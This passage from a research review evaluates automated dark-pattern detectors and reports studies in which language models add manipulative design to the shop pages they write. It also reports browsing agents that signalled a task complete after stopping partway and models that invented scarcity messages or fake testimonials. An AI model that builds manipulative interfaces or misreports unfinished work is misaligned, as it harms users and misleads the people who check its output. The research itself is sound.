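The missed cases also affect estimates of how common each dark pattern is. On the 356 unlabelled sites, the agent reported barriers in 48.6% of completed audits and hidden information in 21.1%. The paper gives the same 21.1% for hidden information on the labelled sites, but this is close to the share the agent flagged there, and the agent's precision and recall imply that the annotators found it on about 45% of those sites. If the agent made errors at the same rates on the unlabelled sites, the true figure there would be about 44%, more than twice the published estimate.

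### Audits that end too soon

Browser-use has a built-in signal that an agent has finished its task. By this signal, the agent completed the process on 95% of the labelled sites and 89% of the others. But in pilot runs, the researchers noticed that the signal sometimes indicated success when the agent had stopped partway, for example without pressing "next page" on a form.

They therefore required the agent to report anything that had blocked it, choosing from six categories and giving evidence. They counted any run with such a report as a failure, whatever the built-in signal indicated. Completion fell to 87% on the labelled sites and 79% on the others. About one in twelve of the runs that the agent had flagged as complete on the labelled sites, and one in nine on the others, were therefore incomplete. A supervisor who relied on the built-in signal could mistake an unfinished audit for a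 finished one that found no dark patterns.

Even the lower figures depend on the agent's own reports. If the agent missed a page of a form without noticing, the run would still count as complete. Such mistakes seemed rare in the pilot runs. A more independent check would compare the form fields the agent listed for each labelled site with those visible in the annotator's recording.

The next table shows the causes of failure across all 456 sites.

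| Cause | Share of failed audits |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, network faults and timeouts | 26.7% |
| Security measures, such as tests that block automated visitors | 25.8% |
| Incomplete use of a form the agent had found | 24.4% |
| No route to a request process found | 10.1% |
| Instructions in a format the agent could not use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| Faults in the agent's planning or output | 5.1% |

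Over half of the failures came from the browsing software, the network or security measures, so a model better at recognising dark patterns would not have prevented them. Some might have disappeared on a second attempt, but the researchers ran each audit only once. They chose not to disguise the agent as a human visitor, because evading a site's security would raise ethical problems. A company can therefore stop such an audit by blocking automated visitors.

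Audits may also fail more often on the most obstructive sites. When the agent could not find a way to make a request, the researchers recorded a failure instead of a dark pattern, since they couldn't tell whether the site or the agent was at fault. This cautious choice could exclude sites with especially well-hidden forms from the results. All the accuracy figures above leave out failed audits, so recall across all sites would be lower.

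### Exploring mobile apps with AppRay

In mobile apps, a detector also has to reach the relevant screens before it can judge them. *From Exploration to Revelation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents AppRay, which uses GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to carry out tasks that are likely to expose dark patterns. It also uses FastBot2, an automated testing tool, to reach as many different screens as possible.

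For each task, a program converts the current screen into a text list of its elements, with their wording, position and state. GPT-4 receives this list along with the task and its previous actions, and chooses whether to tap, scroll, type, go back or stop. The program carries out the action and repeats the cycle until GPT-4 stops or reaches a step limit. For example, when GPT-4 couldn't find the notification settings in the Reddit app's main settings, it went back, tried other tabs and found them under the inbox.

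The two methods complement each other. Across 100 apps, GPT-4 alone reached 29% of the distinct screens while taking only 16% of the actions. FastBot2 alone reached 69%, and fewer than 2% turned up in both searches.

GPT-4 completed 75% of its 556 tasks. The rate was above 80% for looking through notification settings, privacy settings and subscription offers, but 58% for signing out and 30% for choosing a product and proceeding to checkout. The main causes of failure were missing information in the description of the screen and demands for a verification code by email or phone.

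Chen, Wang and colleagues consider task completion secondary because they mainly want to collect more screens. But for some dynamic patterns, the last step matters most. The researchers included the checkout task because it might reveal hidden costs and items slipped into baskets, yet none of the 2,185 dark patterns they labelled belongs to either type. The apps may not have used these tricks, or the exploration may not have gone far enough to find them.

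After exploration, a trained classifier uses the text and images of each part of a screen to suggest possible dark patterns. A set of rules then checks the screens that came before and after that screen. These can rule out a dark pattern as well as provide evidence of one. For example, a pop-up asking for a rating looks like nagging in a screenshot, but not if the user has just tapped a button to rate the app.

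AppRay reached an F1 of 0.76 over all labelled instances. UIGuard and AidUI, the two earlier screenshot detectors, reached 0.30 and 0.12 on the same screens. AppRay had an advantage because its classifier was trained on other apps from the same collection. A later journal version by Chen, Wang, Sun and colleagues raises AppRay's F1 to 0.85.

These averages mostly reflect static patterns because only 149 of the instances involved more than one screen. In the original results, AppRay did poorly on bait and switch, in which a button leads to something unrelated, such as an advertisement. It found 17% of the 67 cases, for an F1 of 0.24. Its F1 was 0.80 for roach motels, which are easy to enter and hard to leave, but there were only six of them.

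The researchers also compared AppRay with two experts on five further apps, giving the experts 15 minutes per app. AppRay reached 114 activities, the units from which Android apps are built, and each expert reached 111. A researcher later labelled 100 dark patterns on the screens AppRay reached, and 64 and 101 on the screens the two experts reached. So AppRay explored about as widely as the experts, but the comparison doesn't show that it detected as much. The paper has a placeholder, "xxx", where the number of dark patterns that AppRay itself found should be.

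Language models have since become a common way to guide automated app testing, according to *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field. But an agent that is good at finishing tasks may skip the evidence an auditor needs. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, found that browsing agents tend to accept cookies because it is the easiest way to continue, so an auditing agent might dismiss a banner it should have examined. *Understanding the Sneaky Patterns of Pop-up Windows in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2025) describes a tool called Poker that instead looks for pop-ups as it explores an app and interacts with the ones it finds.

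### Proposed remedies and what researchers have tested

Sun and colleagues argue that helping agents navigate websites reliably would probably improve audits more than better classification would, but their results leave room for doubt. On the labelled sites, 13% of audits failed, and the agent missed 26% of the dark patterns in the audits it completed. Better navigation would reduce those misses only where the agent had never uncovered the evidence. The researchers suspect that it often hadn't, or that it had lost track of what it had read earlier. They propose three main remedies but have not tested them, since their experiments varied only the prompt.

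The first is to have the agent expand all collapsed content before reaching a verdict. This might raise the low recall for hidden information, but the agent would also need to record how the page looked beforehand, because the expanded page doesn't show that the instructions were ever hidden.

The prompt may also have contributed to this problem. All four versions told the agent not to classify "hidden DOM elements" as dark patterns, and the agent may have applied this rule to text in collapsed sections. The prompt also told the agent not to click directly on "Do Not Sell" links at the foot of a page, although in one reported case such a link is the only working way to request personal data. Rerunning the audits without these two rules would be a simple first test.

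A second remedy is to check the DOM against the screenshot after each action. The DOM shows whether text is a link, and the screenshot shows whether it looks like one. A mismatch would point to a disguised link. Text that is in the DOM but missing from the screenshot would indicate that the agent still had something to open.

The third remedy is a structured memory. Models may compress or drop earlier observations during long tasks, so the agent would keep a separate list of the methods for making a request and the documents required, noting the page where it found each one. For the company with contradictory instructions, the list would contain "email accepted" from one page and "web form only" from another, and the agent could compare the two entries.

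Such a list might also help judges that monitor another agent's work. Judges may have scored low on individual steps in *DECEPTICON* partly because they forgot what they had already found. A judge lost marks if it identified a dark pattern on one step but missed it on a later step where it was still present.

AppRay already has a simple form of memory, since its rules use earlier screens and actions. But when its developers removed parts of the system to measure how much each part contributed, they tested only the classifier's components and training methods. They did not run a version without the rules, so the results don't show how much this history helped.

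Sun and colleagues also suggest recording facts separately from judgments, letting the agent mark borderline cases as uncertain, and saving its progress so it can resume after a crash. Before building any of this, researchers could give the same model the annotators' recordings of the 100 sites and ask only for verdicts. If the model found most of the hidden information, the main weakness would be how the agent explores websites. If it still missed most cases, opening more pages would not be enough.

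## What the accuracy figures show and what they leave out

The data-broker agent's F1 of 0.81 falls between RoBERTa's 0.975 on snippets of shop text and DPGuard's 0.35 on website screenshots. All three figures can be correct because the researchers counted different things.

### One detector, four scores

The browser-extension version of AutoBot uses the small T5 model. Depending on the counting method, the results that Nayak and colleagues report for each type of dark pattern yield four different F1 scores for this detector on the same pages.

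| Method of counting | F1 |
|---|---|
| By type, with equal weight for every type | 0.48 |
| By type, weighted by number of examples | 0.59 |
| Dark pattern or not, whatever the type | 0.82 |
| By type, weighted by examples, with "no dark pattern" as a type | 0.92 |

A macro average gives every type equal weight. A micro average pools all the verdicts, so common types dominate it, much as they do in the two weighted scores here. T5's macro average is low because visual interference, on which it scored 0.05, counts as much as forced action, which has almost nine times as many examples. Including "no dark pattern" raises the score to 0.92 because 93% of the elements are harmless and T5 correctly labels nearly all of them.

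The 0.82 figure is the relevant one for someone who wants a warning while browsing. An investigator pursuing one practice needs the score for that type of dark pattern, which an average doesn't show.

The unit being scored also matters, because a larger unit, such as a whole task instead of a single step, gives a detector more chances to catch a dark pattern and more chances to raise a false alarm. The extra chances help explain why the weakest judge in *DECEPTICON* was right on only 32% of steps but caught the dark pattern in most tasks. If a dark pattern appears on three steps and errors are independent, such a judge would catch it at least once in 69% of tasks.

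AidUI's F1 score does not measure whether the detector marks the right part of the screen. Mansur and colleagues tested this separately by comparing the boxes AidUI drew around dark patterns with boxes drawn by people, and found an average overlap of 16%. The figure rose to 83% when they gave full credit to any box that lay inside the human one, because AidUI tends to mark the words while people mark the whole panel.

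The next table compares six published scores.

| Detector | F1 | Unit | Verdict | Share of units with a dark pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.975 | Text snippet | Present or absent | 50% |
| AutoBot with Gemini | 0.93 | Page element | Present or absent | 7% |
| Data-broker agent | 0.81 | One type on one website | Present or absent | About 37% |
| UIGuard | 0.79 | App screen | Which types | 21% |
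| AidUI | 0.65 | App or web screen | Which types | 51% |
| DPGuard | 0.35 (macro) | Web screen | Which types | About 75% |

Li and colleagues compare the four tools in their survey that have overall scores and rank the text classifiers of Yada and colleagues first, well above AidUI. The ranking reflects differences between the tasks more than differences between the tools, because those classifiers only had to sort isolated snippets into two groups, while AidUI had to read an image and name the type of dark pattern.

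A detector can also score highly against labels that were barely checked. UMBRA, the cookie-banner detector with 99% accuracy, was tested against labels that came mostly from one person. Singh and colleagues report that the lead researcher labelled 500 websites and a second researcher reviewed 50 of them. The second researcher used snapshots that UMBRA had collected, so the review couldn't catch anything the snapshots had missed.

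### Testing detectors on other researchers' data

Running several tools on the same screens should allow a fairer comparison. Shi and colleagues ran AidUI and UIGuard on their own collection, which includes most of the screens from both tools' original tests. AidUI had an F1 of 0.73 and UIGuard 0.45 for detecting whether a screen contained any dark pattern.

Most of this gap comes from how common dark patterns were in each set of screens. The published scores imply that they appeared on about 54% of AidUI's screens but only 22% of UIGuard's. If each tool had kept its own error rates on a set with dark patterns on 48% of screens, as in ResNet101's set, AidUI would have had an F1 score of 0.69 and UIGuard 0.66. A program that flagged every screen in that set would have scored 0.65.

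False alarms were the main problem. AidUI flagged 54% of the clean screens, compared with 15% in its developers' test. UIGuard flagged 41%, compared with at most about 9% in its original test, a limit implied by its 93% accuracy there. Unfamiliar designs probably don't explain all of the increase, because UIGuard's own dataset supplied most of the clean screens in the new collection. Different settings and the inclusion of websites, which UIGuard was not designed for, may also have contributed.

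UIGuard's results by type on mobile screens show where its original scores held up. The table gives the number of examples in brackets.

| Type | F1 in the original test | F1 in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Small close button | 0.97 (684) | 0.94 (747) |
| Collecting unnecessary data by default | 0.73 (117) | 0.74 (206) |
| Paying to avoid advertisements | 0.88 (97) | 0.73 (106) |
| Preselection | 0.80 (232) | 0.45 (356) |
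| False hierarchy | 0.53 (273) | 0.42 (559) |
| Disguised advertisements | 0.33 (46) | 0.15 (883) |
| Countdown before an advertisement closes | 0.75 (4) | 0.21 (77) |
| Charging after a trial ends | 1.00 (1) | 0.04 (48) |

The perfect score came from a single example, and the score fell sharply when there were 48 examples. The score for small close buttons held up, but most of the examples were probably the same ones as before. Shi and colleagues had also broadened some definitions. For instance, they count advertising banners at the top or bottom of a screen as disguised advertisements, which UIGuard's rules did not.

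In its developers' test, AidUI did better on websites (0.79) than on mobile apps (0.60). The re-test reversed that order, with a micro average of 0.32 on websites and 0.59 on apps. Clean screens raised the app score, but the websites also contained different dark patterns from those in the original test. Messages about stock, demand, deadlines and other shoppers made up 85% of AidUI's original website examples, while the category that covers most such messages accounts for only 9% in the new collection.

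Shi and colleagues conclude that DPGuard outperforms both older tools. On mobile screens its micro average was 0.73, against 0.67 for UIGuard and 0.59 for AidUI. But this average counts "no dark pattern" as a type, and DPGuard scored 0.98 on it while UIGuard scored 0.81. If screens without dark patterns were excluded, DPGuard and UIGuard would both score roughly 0.55, assuming that each tool assigned about as many labels as there were to find. DPGuard's filter had scored only 0.88 on such screens when it had not seen them in training, so the 0.98 is probably partly due to the test including images from the training set.

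The macro averages, 0.44 for DPGuard and 0.29 for UIGuard, also exaggerate the difference, because every type that UIGuard doesn't support counts as a zero. On the 13 labels that both tools can assign, including "no dark pattern", the averages are 0.54 and 0.48. Of the 12 actual dark patterns among them, each tool did better on six.

Nayak and colleagues then ran DPGuard on AutoBot's test websites. DPGuard's F1 score ranged from 0.00 for trick wording to 0.55 for disguised advertisements, while AutoBot with Gemini scored between 0.76 and 0.97. But they evaluated AutoBot element by element and DPGuard page by page, and they had to translate DPGuard's labels into their own taxonomy.

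The translation put DPGuard at a disadvantage. Its "toying with emotion" category includes countdown timers, low-stock messages and messages that shame people who decline, but Nayak and colleagues matched the whole category to shaming. A page that DPGuard had correctly flagged for a countdown could therefore count as a false alarm, which may be why only 5% of its flags for shaming were right. Preselection translates more directly, but DPGuard still found just 14% of those cases, although this figure is imprecise because only 18 elements of that type were labelled.

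Nayak and colleagues also report that DPGuard achieved a macro score of only 0.3452 on websites. This matches, to four decimal places, the average that Shi and colleagues had published, so it is almost certainly the same result rather than independent confirmation. The figure is also too low, because it is the sum of 20 scores divided by 22, which gives zeros to two types that Shi and colleagues had removed for lack of examples. Another type had no examples on websites. Leaving out all three raises the average to 0.40.

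Developers of a competing tool ran both re-tests, and they knew their own system best. A neutral test would need a shared set of new screens, labels that every tool can produce, and an agreed unit of analysis.

### What happens when dark patterns are rarer

AutoBot with Gemini has the best results on real web pages, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.90. Its test set contained 1,779 dark patterns and 22,618 harmless elements. AutoBot must therefore have correctly flagged about 1,726 dark patterns and wrongly flagged about 192 harmless elements, a false-alarm rate of 0.85%.

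This rate is low, but dark patterns were common in the test, partly because about half of the websites came from a list of known offenders. If dark patterns made up only 0.5% of elements and AutoBot made errors at the same rates, its precision would be

(0.97 × 0.005) ÷ (0.97 × 0.005 + 0.0085 × 0.995) ≈ 0.36

The table shows the results for 100,000 elements at several base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
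|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3%, as in the test | 7,073 | 788 | 90% |
| 1% | 970 | 842 | 54% |
| 0.5% | 485 | 846 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 849 | 10% |

The realistic base rate is hard to know. Mathur and colleagues found about one dark pattern for every six shopping websites, a count they considered a lower bound. At 21 elements per site, the average in AutoBot's test, that would be about 0.8% of elements. When AutoBot labelled 11,118 websites to create training data, it flagged about 10% of elements. A third of those flags were for disguised advertisements, a type missing from the earlier dataset, so the two figures differ partly because they use different definitions.

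A precision of 36% could still be good enough for screening. A reviewer would check 1,331 flagged elements, instead of all 100,000, to find 485 dark patterns. But if a platform automatically blocked whatever AutoBot flagged, nearly two thirds of the blocked elements would be harmless.

False alarms also add up across a page. An honest page with 21 elements has a 0.9915²¹ chance of having no false flags, or about 84%, so about 16% of such pages would have at least one. The T5 version has a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%, so nearly half of them would have a false flag. People who install the extension could quickly learn to ignore it.

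This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. A site that sells shop templates might have a dozen harmless promotional messages that AutoBot misreads, while most other sites have none. Clustering would reduce the share of honest pages with a false flag without reducing the total number of false flags. The error rate could also differ on other kinds of page. In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, false alarms came mainly from legitimate but assertive pop-ups, cookie banners and introductory windows, so a site with many of these would get more false flags.

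### What unfinished audits hide

Recall usually covers only the material that a detector managed to examine. The data-broker agent's 74% leaves out failed audits, which Sun and colleagues put at 21% on the 356 unlabelled websites. If dark patterns are equally common on the sites where audits failed and the agent's recall elsewhere stays the same, the agent would find

0.744 × 0.79 ≈ 0.59

or about 59% of all the dark patterns of the eight types tested. For hidden information, the type it missed most often, the figure would be about 32%.

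True overall recall could be lower, because audits may fail more often on the most obstructive sites. If dark patterns were 1.5 times as common on the sites where audits failed, recall would fall to about 53%.

A failed audit is less harmful if someone knows about it. About 75 of the 356 audits failed, few enough for a person to repeat by hand. If that person found everything on those sites, overall recall would rise to about 80%. The dark patterns the agent missed in completed audits are harder to find, because nothing indicates which sites need another look.

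Researchers also differ in how they count material that a detector never reaches. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* attributes its missed cases to dark patterns several clicks deep, beyond where its crawler stopped, and counts them as false negatives, which lowers its recall. Sun and colleagues would exclude a similar case from their recall calculation if the agent reported that it could not continue.

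### Types that no tool looks for

A detector can also miss a dark pattern because its developers never included that type. Li and colleagues used a method they call the Dark Pattern Analysis Framework to build their taxonomy and compare eight tools from 2019 to 2023 against it. Together, the tools covered 31 of its 68 types (reported as 45.5%), and no single tool covered more than 15.

Combining text and image evidence helped cover more types of dark pattern. The six tools that read text covered 22 types and the two that used images covered 19, but only ten types appeared in both groups. The nine types covered only by the image tools included the small close button, which has no words to read.

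These counts show what developers said their tools could detect. Li and colleagues ran no tests, and only three of the eight tools were open source. A type counted as covered even if the tool was bad at finding it. For example, one text-based tool counted towards coverage of forced registration even though its precision was 4% and its F1 was 0.08.

Newer detectors cover some of the missing types. The data-broker agent looks for privacy mazes, conflicting information, information without context, ambiguous links and hidden information, none of which the eight tools covered. DPGuard adds detection of virtual currencies that obscure real prices. With these six, coverage rises to at least 37 of 68 types, or 54%. Many of the remaining types involve design that keeps people engaged, such as infinite scrolling, or unnecessarily complex language. Li and colleagues point out that there is no clear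 standard for when language is too complex, which makes examples hard to label.

### Caught well, caught poorly and untested

The final table collects the results for particular types, as F1 scores unless stated otherwise. "Caught well" means that at least one detector scored about 0.9 on real interfaces, not that detectors in general do so.

| Result | Dark pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caught well | Urgency and scarcity messages | AutoBot 0.95, though it can't check whether the claims are true |
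| Caught well | Shaming people who decline | AutoBot 0.97, on 42 examples |
| Caught well | Small close buttons | UIGuard 0.94 to 0.97, but DPGuard 0.49 on mobile screens |
| Caught well | Extra steps and excessive identity checks | Data-broker agent 0.93 and 0.88 |
| Caught poorly or unevenly | Options of unequal prominence | AutoBot 0.83 with Gemini and 0.17 with T5; UIGuard 0.42 in the re-test |
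| Caught poorly or unevenly | Preselected options | AutoBot 0.76, on 18 examples; DPGuard 0.55 on mobile screens and 0.28 on websites |
| Caught poorly or unevenly | Disguised advertisements | DPGuard 0.81 to 0.85; UIGuard 0.15 in the re-test |
| Caught poorly or unevenly | Information hidden within a process | Data-broker agent 0.55, with a recall of 40.5% |
| Caught poorly or unevenly | Buttons that lead to something unrelated | AppRay 0.24 |
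| Largely untested | Items slipped into a basket | Shi and colleagues dropped the type, with seven examples; AutoBot excludes it |
| Largely untested | Infinite scrolling and similar designs | No tool or dataset in the survey by Li and colleagues |
| Largely untested | Processes that an agent cannot finish | Sun and colleagues excluded them from accuracy scores |
| Largely untested | Pages in languages other than English | Nayak and colleagues removed them from AutoBot's tests |

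## Dark patterns in interfaces written by AI

Nearly all the dark patterns in those accuracy tests came from interfaces that people designed. Language models now write web pages too, and in experiments, models from 2024 and 2025 often included dark patterns nobody asked for. The rate depends on what the annotators count as a dark pattern and on whether the request mentions sales.

### An audit of 1,296 shop components

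In the two studies in *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues had language models write separate parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel or a membership form. The first study covered 15 kinds of component and four models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions differed only in whose interests they stressed. One version mentioned business goals such as larger orders and returning visitors, another mentioned usability, and a baseline favoured neither. Six attempts at each combination produced 1,080 components.

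Four people with backgrounds in interaction design labelled the components by hand, using Gray and colleagues' ontology. They disagreed a good deal at first and had to sharpen several definitions. Their agreement then averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that here gives partial credit when two annotators' lists of dark patterns overlap. A dark pattern counted only if at least two annotators had found it in the same component.

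They found at least one in 603 components, or 55.8%, and two or more in 30.6%.

| Interests stressed in the prompt | Components with a dark pattern | Dark patterns in total |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 46.7% | 263 |
| Neither (baseline) | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business | 68.3% | 504 |

The business prompt added 15.8 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The user prompt removed only 5.8 points, which could be due to chance.

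The kind of component mattered even more. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a dark pattern, as did 69 of the 72 membership sign-up forms and 59 of the 72 cancellation forms, but only four of the 72 search panels did. The most extreme cancellation forms let members pause their membership but not end it. A subscription page like the hypothetical one is therefore among the riskier things to ask a model for.

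### How much depends on the definition

The annotators recorded 1,061 dark patterns. Of these, 226 used colour to stir emotion, such as a red button for buying. Another 114 left out information, such as a privacy policy on a sign-up form, and 109 were forms that forced people to register or sign in. These three groups make up 42% of the total, and each is open to dispute. Many honest shops use red buttons, and a form generated on its own can't show whether the rest of the site would have linked to a privacy policy or let visitors shop without registering.

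An earlier version, *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), found dark patterns in just over a third of 312 components. Its annotators judged only screenshots, using six broad attributes instead of the detailed ontology. The earlier version also tested older models, but because the annotation methods differed, the rise to 55.8% doesn't show that newer models are more manipulative.

Comparisons with human designers are also difficult. Interface interference accounted for 63.2% of the dark patterns in the AI-written components, but only 5.6% of those that Mathur and colleagues found on real shopping sites. Mathur and colleagues used a text-based search, which would have missed most visual examples. This weakens Chen and colleagues' inference that language models rely more on visual presentation than people do. For the same reason, the share of AI-written components with dark patterns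 (55.8%) can't be compared with the share of shopping sites with them (11.1%).

The mixture of dark patterns still matters for oversight because detectors don't handle all types equally well. They are unreliable at detecting options of unequal prominence, a form of interface interference, and most can only flag something that is present on the page. A detector would need information about what a sign-up form should contain before it could flag a missing privacy policy.

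### What the models' design rationales added

After labelling the first 30 components, the annotators found that they often couldn't tell from the screen alone whether a design was manipulative. Chen and colleagues therefore had the models explain what each component looks like and why, what makes it appear, and what users can do with it.

The models' answers about appearance often linked colour to sales, describing red and orange buttons as a way to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". The answers about behaviour included details that a screenshot could not show. One described a harmless-looking sign-up form that appeared after a visitor had browsed for a set time, and neither the descriptions nor the designs gave people a way to close forms like this. The annotators also added a type called "no way back" for components that let people go forward but not undo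 a step. They used it only when the model had described the component as covering the rest of the page, because otherwise people could use the browser's back button.

These descriptions go beyond the code the models produced. Chen and colleagues excluded JavaScript, which would normally control when a form appears, to keep the labelling manageable. Someone who copied the code into a website would get the form without the trigger. The rationale is useful for showing how the model would have the form used, but the finished code doesn't include that behaviour.

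The explanations of colour have a different weakness. "Red creates urgency" is common marketing advice, so a model can give that explanation for any red button, whatever led it to choose red. The instructions also told the model to write the code before answering the questions, so the explanation, like AutoBot's reasons, may have come too late to influence the result. Researchers could test the explanation by telling the model that the shop doesn't want to create urgency. If the button stayed red, urgency probably wasn't the reason for the colour.

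The rationales may also have inflated the effect of the business prompt. A model told to increase orders might write that a red button boosts sales, while the same model under the baseline prompt might describe an identical button as cheerful. Annotators who read both answers could then label the two buttons differently. Interface interference made up 175 of the 210 additional dark patterns under the business prompt, so the inflation could be large. Relabeling the screens without the rationales, or with rationales swapped between prompts, would show how large it is.

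A model's rationale for its design is more useful for spotting possible dark patterns than for ruling them out. If the model writes that a form can't be closed, a reviewer knows what to look for, but the reviewer learns almost nothing when the model calls a button friendly.

### Twenty people and a shoe shop

People who use AI to build a page usually ask for several rounds of changes. Krauß, McGill and colleagues studied this in *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), in which 20 participants used ChatGPT, mainly with GPT-4o, to build pages for a fictitious shoe company. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. They then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page so that more customers would choose the company's own shoe or join the newsletter.

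The researchers wanted ChatGPT to make the design decisions, so participants' prompts could not name elements such as buttons, ask for operations such as enlarging something, or use words such as "force". The researchers collected 50 sessions and excluded 30, some for breaking these rules and others because they were incomplete or looked like the work of bots.

Of the 20 first drafts, 14 had no dark patterns. After two rounds of requests, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Common additions were discounts, visually dominant products, customer testimonials and limited-time offers. In one chat, ChatGPT suggested a countdown or a low-stock message "to create a fear of missing out". ChatGPT warned about a dark pattern only once, when it said a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were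 satisfied with their pages, and only four raised moral concerns, mostly about invented reviews or pressure on customers.

Some of these counts are debatable too. Of the 101 dark patterns in the final pages, 30 belong to four types that Krauß and colleagues added to the existing ontology and themselves call arguable. The largest of the four is "(fake) discount", with 18 cases. The shop didn't exist, so every price and review had to be invented. But the code was ready to use, and a real shop that published the testimonials unchanged would be deceiving its customers.

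The study also had no comparison group. Pages tend to accumulate features over several rounds, so some of the increase might have occurred even if participants had asked for changes unrelated to sales. This is less of a concern in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the models wrote every component in one step and the business goal still increased the number of dark patterns.

Krauß and colleagues repeated five of the conversations with two other models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages contained a total of 22 dark patterns and Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained five, compared with 30 for ChatGPT. Gemini sometimes recommended changes without putting them into the code. The comparison is also unfair to ChatGPT, because the researchers chose three of the five conversations for their especially high counts with ChatGPT. Claude was the only model to warn explicitly about ethics and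 the law, and it did so in one conversation.

### Asking a model to avoid or remove dark patterns

In their second study, Chen and colleagues tested three more prompts on six kinds of component, using the models with the highest and lowest rates in the first study. One prompt told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. Another listed six things not to do, such as hiding important information. The third listed 12 human values to respect, including privacy, informed consent and helping users "feel calm and in control". The models wrote 216 new components, which the table compares with matching components from the first study.

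| Prompt | Both models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.2% | 22 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| User interests | 56.9% | 19 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Avoid deceptive design | 48.6% | 17 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Six things not to do | 45.8% | 16 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Twelve human values | 38.9% | 11 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

The values prompt did best, 15.3 points below the baseline, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's stayed the same. Some of the values closely match what the annotators were counting. A model that discloses how it uses personal data won't be marked down for a missing privacy policy, and one that tries to keep users calm will probably choose fewer red buttons. These changes are improvements by the study's definitions, but they may not extend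 to manipulation that isn't on the list.

Editing an existing page gave better results. For *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) built 26 small web designs, 22 with dark patterns and four without. They gave GPT-4o the code of each and asked it to "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back for another round, up to ten times. They ran the whole process five times per design. They also wrote an improved prompt that added 12 rules for the first round, based on mistakes they had seen with the short prompt.

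Later papers give the method's success rate as either 45% or 91%. Both figures come from the third round, which had the best results, but they are based on different prompts and different definitions of success.

| Result for designs with dark patterns | Short prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Fully or partly removed | 69% | 91% |
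| Page broken or essential content wrong | 16% | 3% |

The 45% counts only full removal with the short prompt, while the 91% also counts partial removal and comes from the improved prompt. The rules raised full removal by 27 percentage points, and full or partial removal by 22. But Schäfer and colleagues tested the rules on the same designs that had suggested them, and only one author rated the improved results. They also tried the method on parts of three real websites and reported promising results, but no success rate.

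Some of the failures are a warning for nonverbal oversight. With the short prompt, GPT-4o quickly removed wording that shamed people who declined, but it often greyed out one of the buttons, replacing a verbal dark pattern with a visual one. It also reversed the meaning of some confusingly worded checkboxes, and even with the improved prompt it sometimes added that a subscription could be cancelled at any time. That addition would make the dark pattern worse on the subscription page, where users can cancel only by telephone. Schäfer and colleagues left out most obstruction and forced action because rewriting a page on the user's device can't change how the company runs its service.

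### Copied, requested or learned from a reward

An AI-written dark pattern could have at least three origins. The model may have copied it from web pages in its training data, a client may have asked for it, or a system may have learned that it raises a measured reward, such as sales. The page can look the same in each case, but the remedy depends on the origin.

The usual explanation for dark patterns that appear under neutral prompts is that models copy them from their training data. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) describes how copied patterns could reach real websites. In vibe coding, people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Their descriptions are often vague, so the model fills in the layout, colours and content, and people without design training may accept what it proposes. The 52.5% rate under the baseline prompt fits the copying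 explanation, but that prompt told models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", which invites imitation. None of these experiments traced a dark pattern to the training data. Comparing models trained with and without manipulative pages would be a more direct test.

There is stronger evidence that models produce dark patterns on request. Nwokeji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate interface images containing them for their tests. When Krauß and colleagues asked ChatGPT to invent new types, it displayed a warning and then described eight. The request doesn't have to be explicit. Chen and colleagues got many more dark patterns by changing only the stated interests. A client who asks for more sales may not want manipulation at all, but the model can still pursue that goal by copying familiar methods from its training data. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*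 (2026) studies a similar conflict of interest in chat assistants, where the business that runs the assistant gives it a goal and the assistant's fluent advice harms customers.

An AI system could learn dark patterns from a reward only if it tried different designs, measured the results and adjusted. If a pale "No thanks" link raised sales, the system could come to prefer it without being asked to use it or having an example to copy. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* says this already happens, and describes systems that show prompts when users are tired and invent scarcity messages, but it reports no measurements of such a system.

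The paper's data measure a detector's performance, so they can't show how often AI systems produce dark patterns, or why. The test set has 2,100 web pages, half with dark patterns, and the description doesn't indicate that AI wrote them. The reported results are also inconsistent. A precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 on this set mean that the detector missed 12% of the manipulative pages and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones, but the error analysis gives 9% and 7%.

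The experiments by Chen and Krauß and their colleagues don't test learning from sales either, because no model received feedback from customers. Human ratings during the models' original training may have favoured persuasive pages, but neither study can separate that from copying. A direct test would reward one copy of a model for simulated purchases and another for customers finding what they wanted, then compare their pages under the same neutral prompt. (Training against a judge's score would be another case of learning from a reward.)

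Neither audit includes a model released in 2026. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes an audit of current design tools such as Cursor, v0 and Framer AI but reports no results yet. It would collect 600 designs under four kinds of prompt: neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative. Comparing the neutral designs with the business-oriented ones would help separate a tool's defaults from its response to a client's goals. The existing audits count a red button and a hidden charge equally, but Lin would weight each dark pattern by severity, with 1 point for a nagging pop-up and 5 for a free trial that becomes a paid subscription without warning.

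## Whether detectors can be gamed

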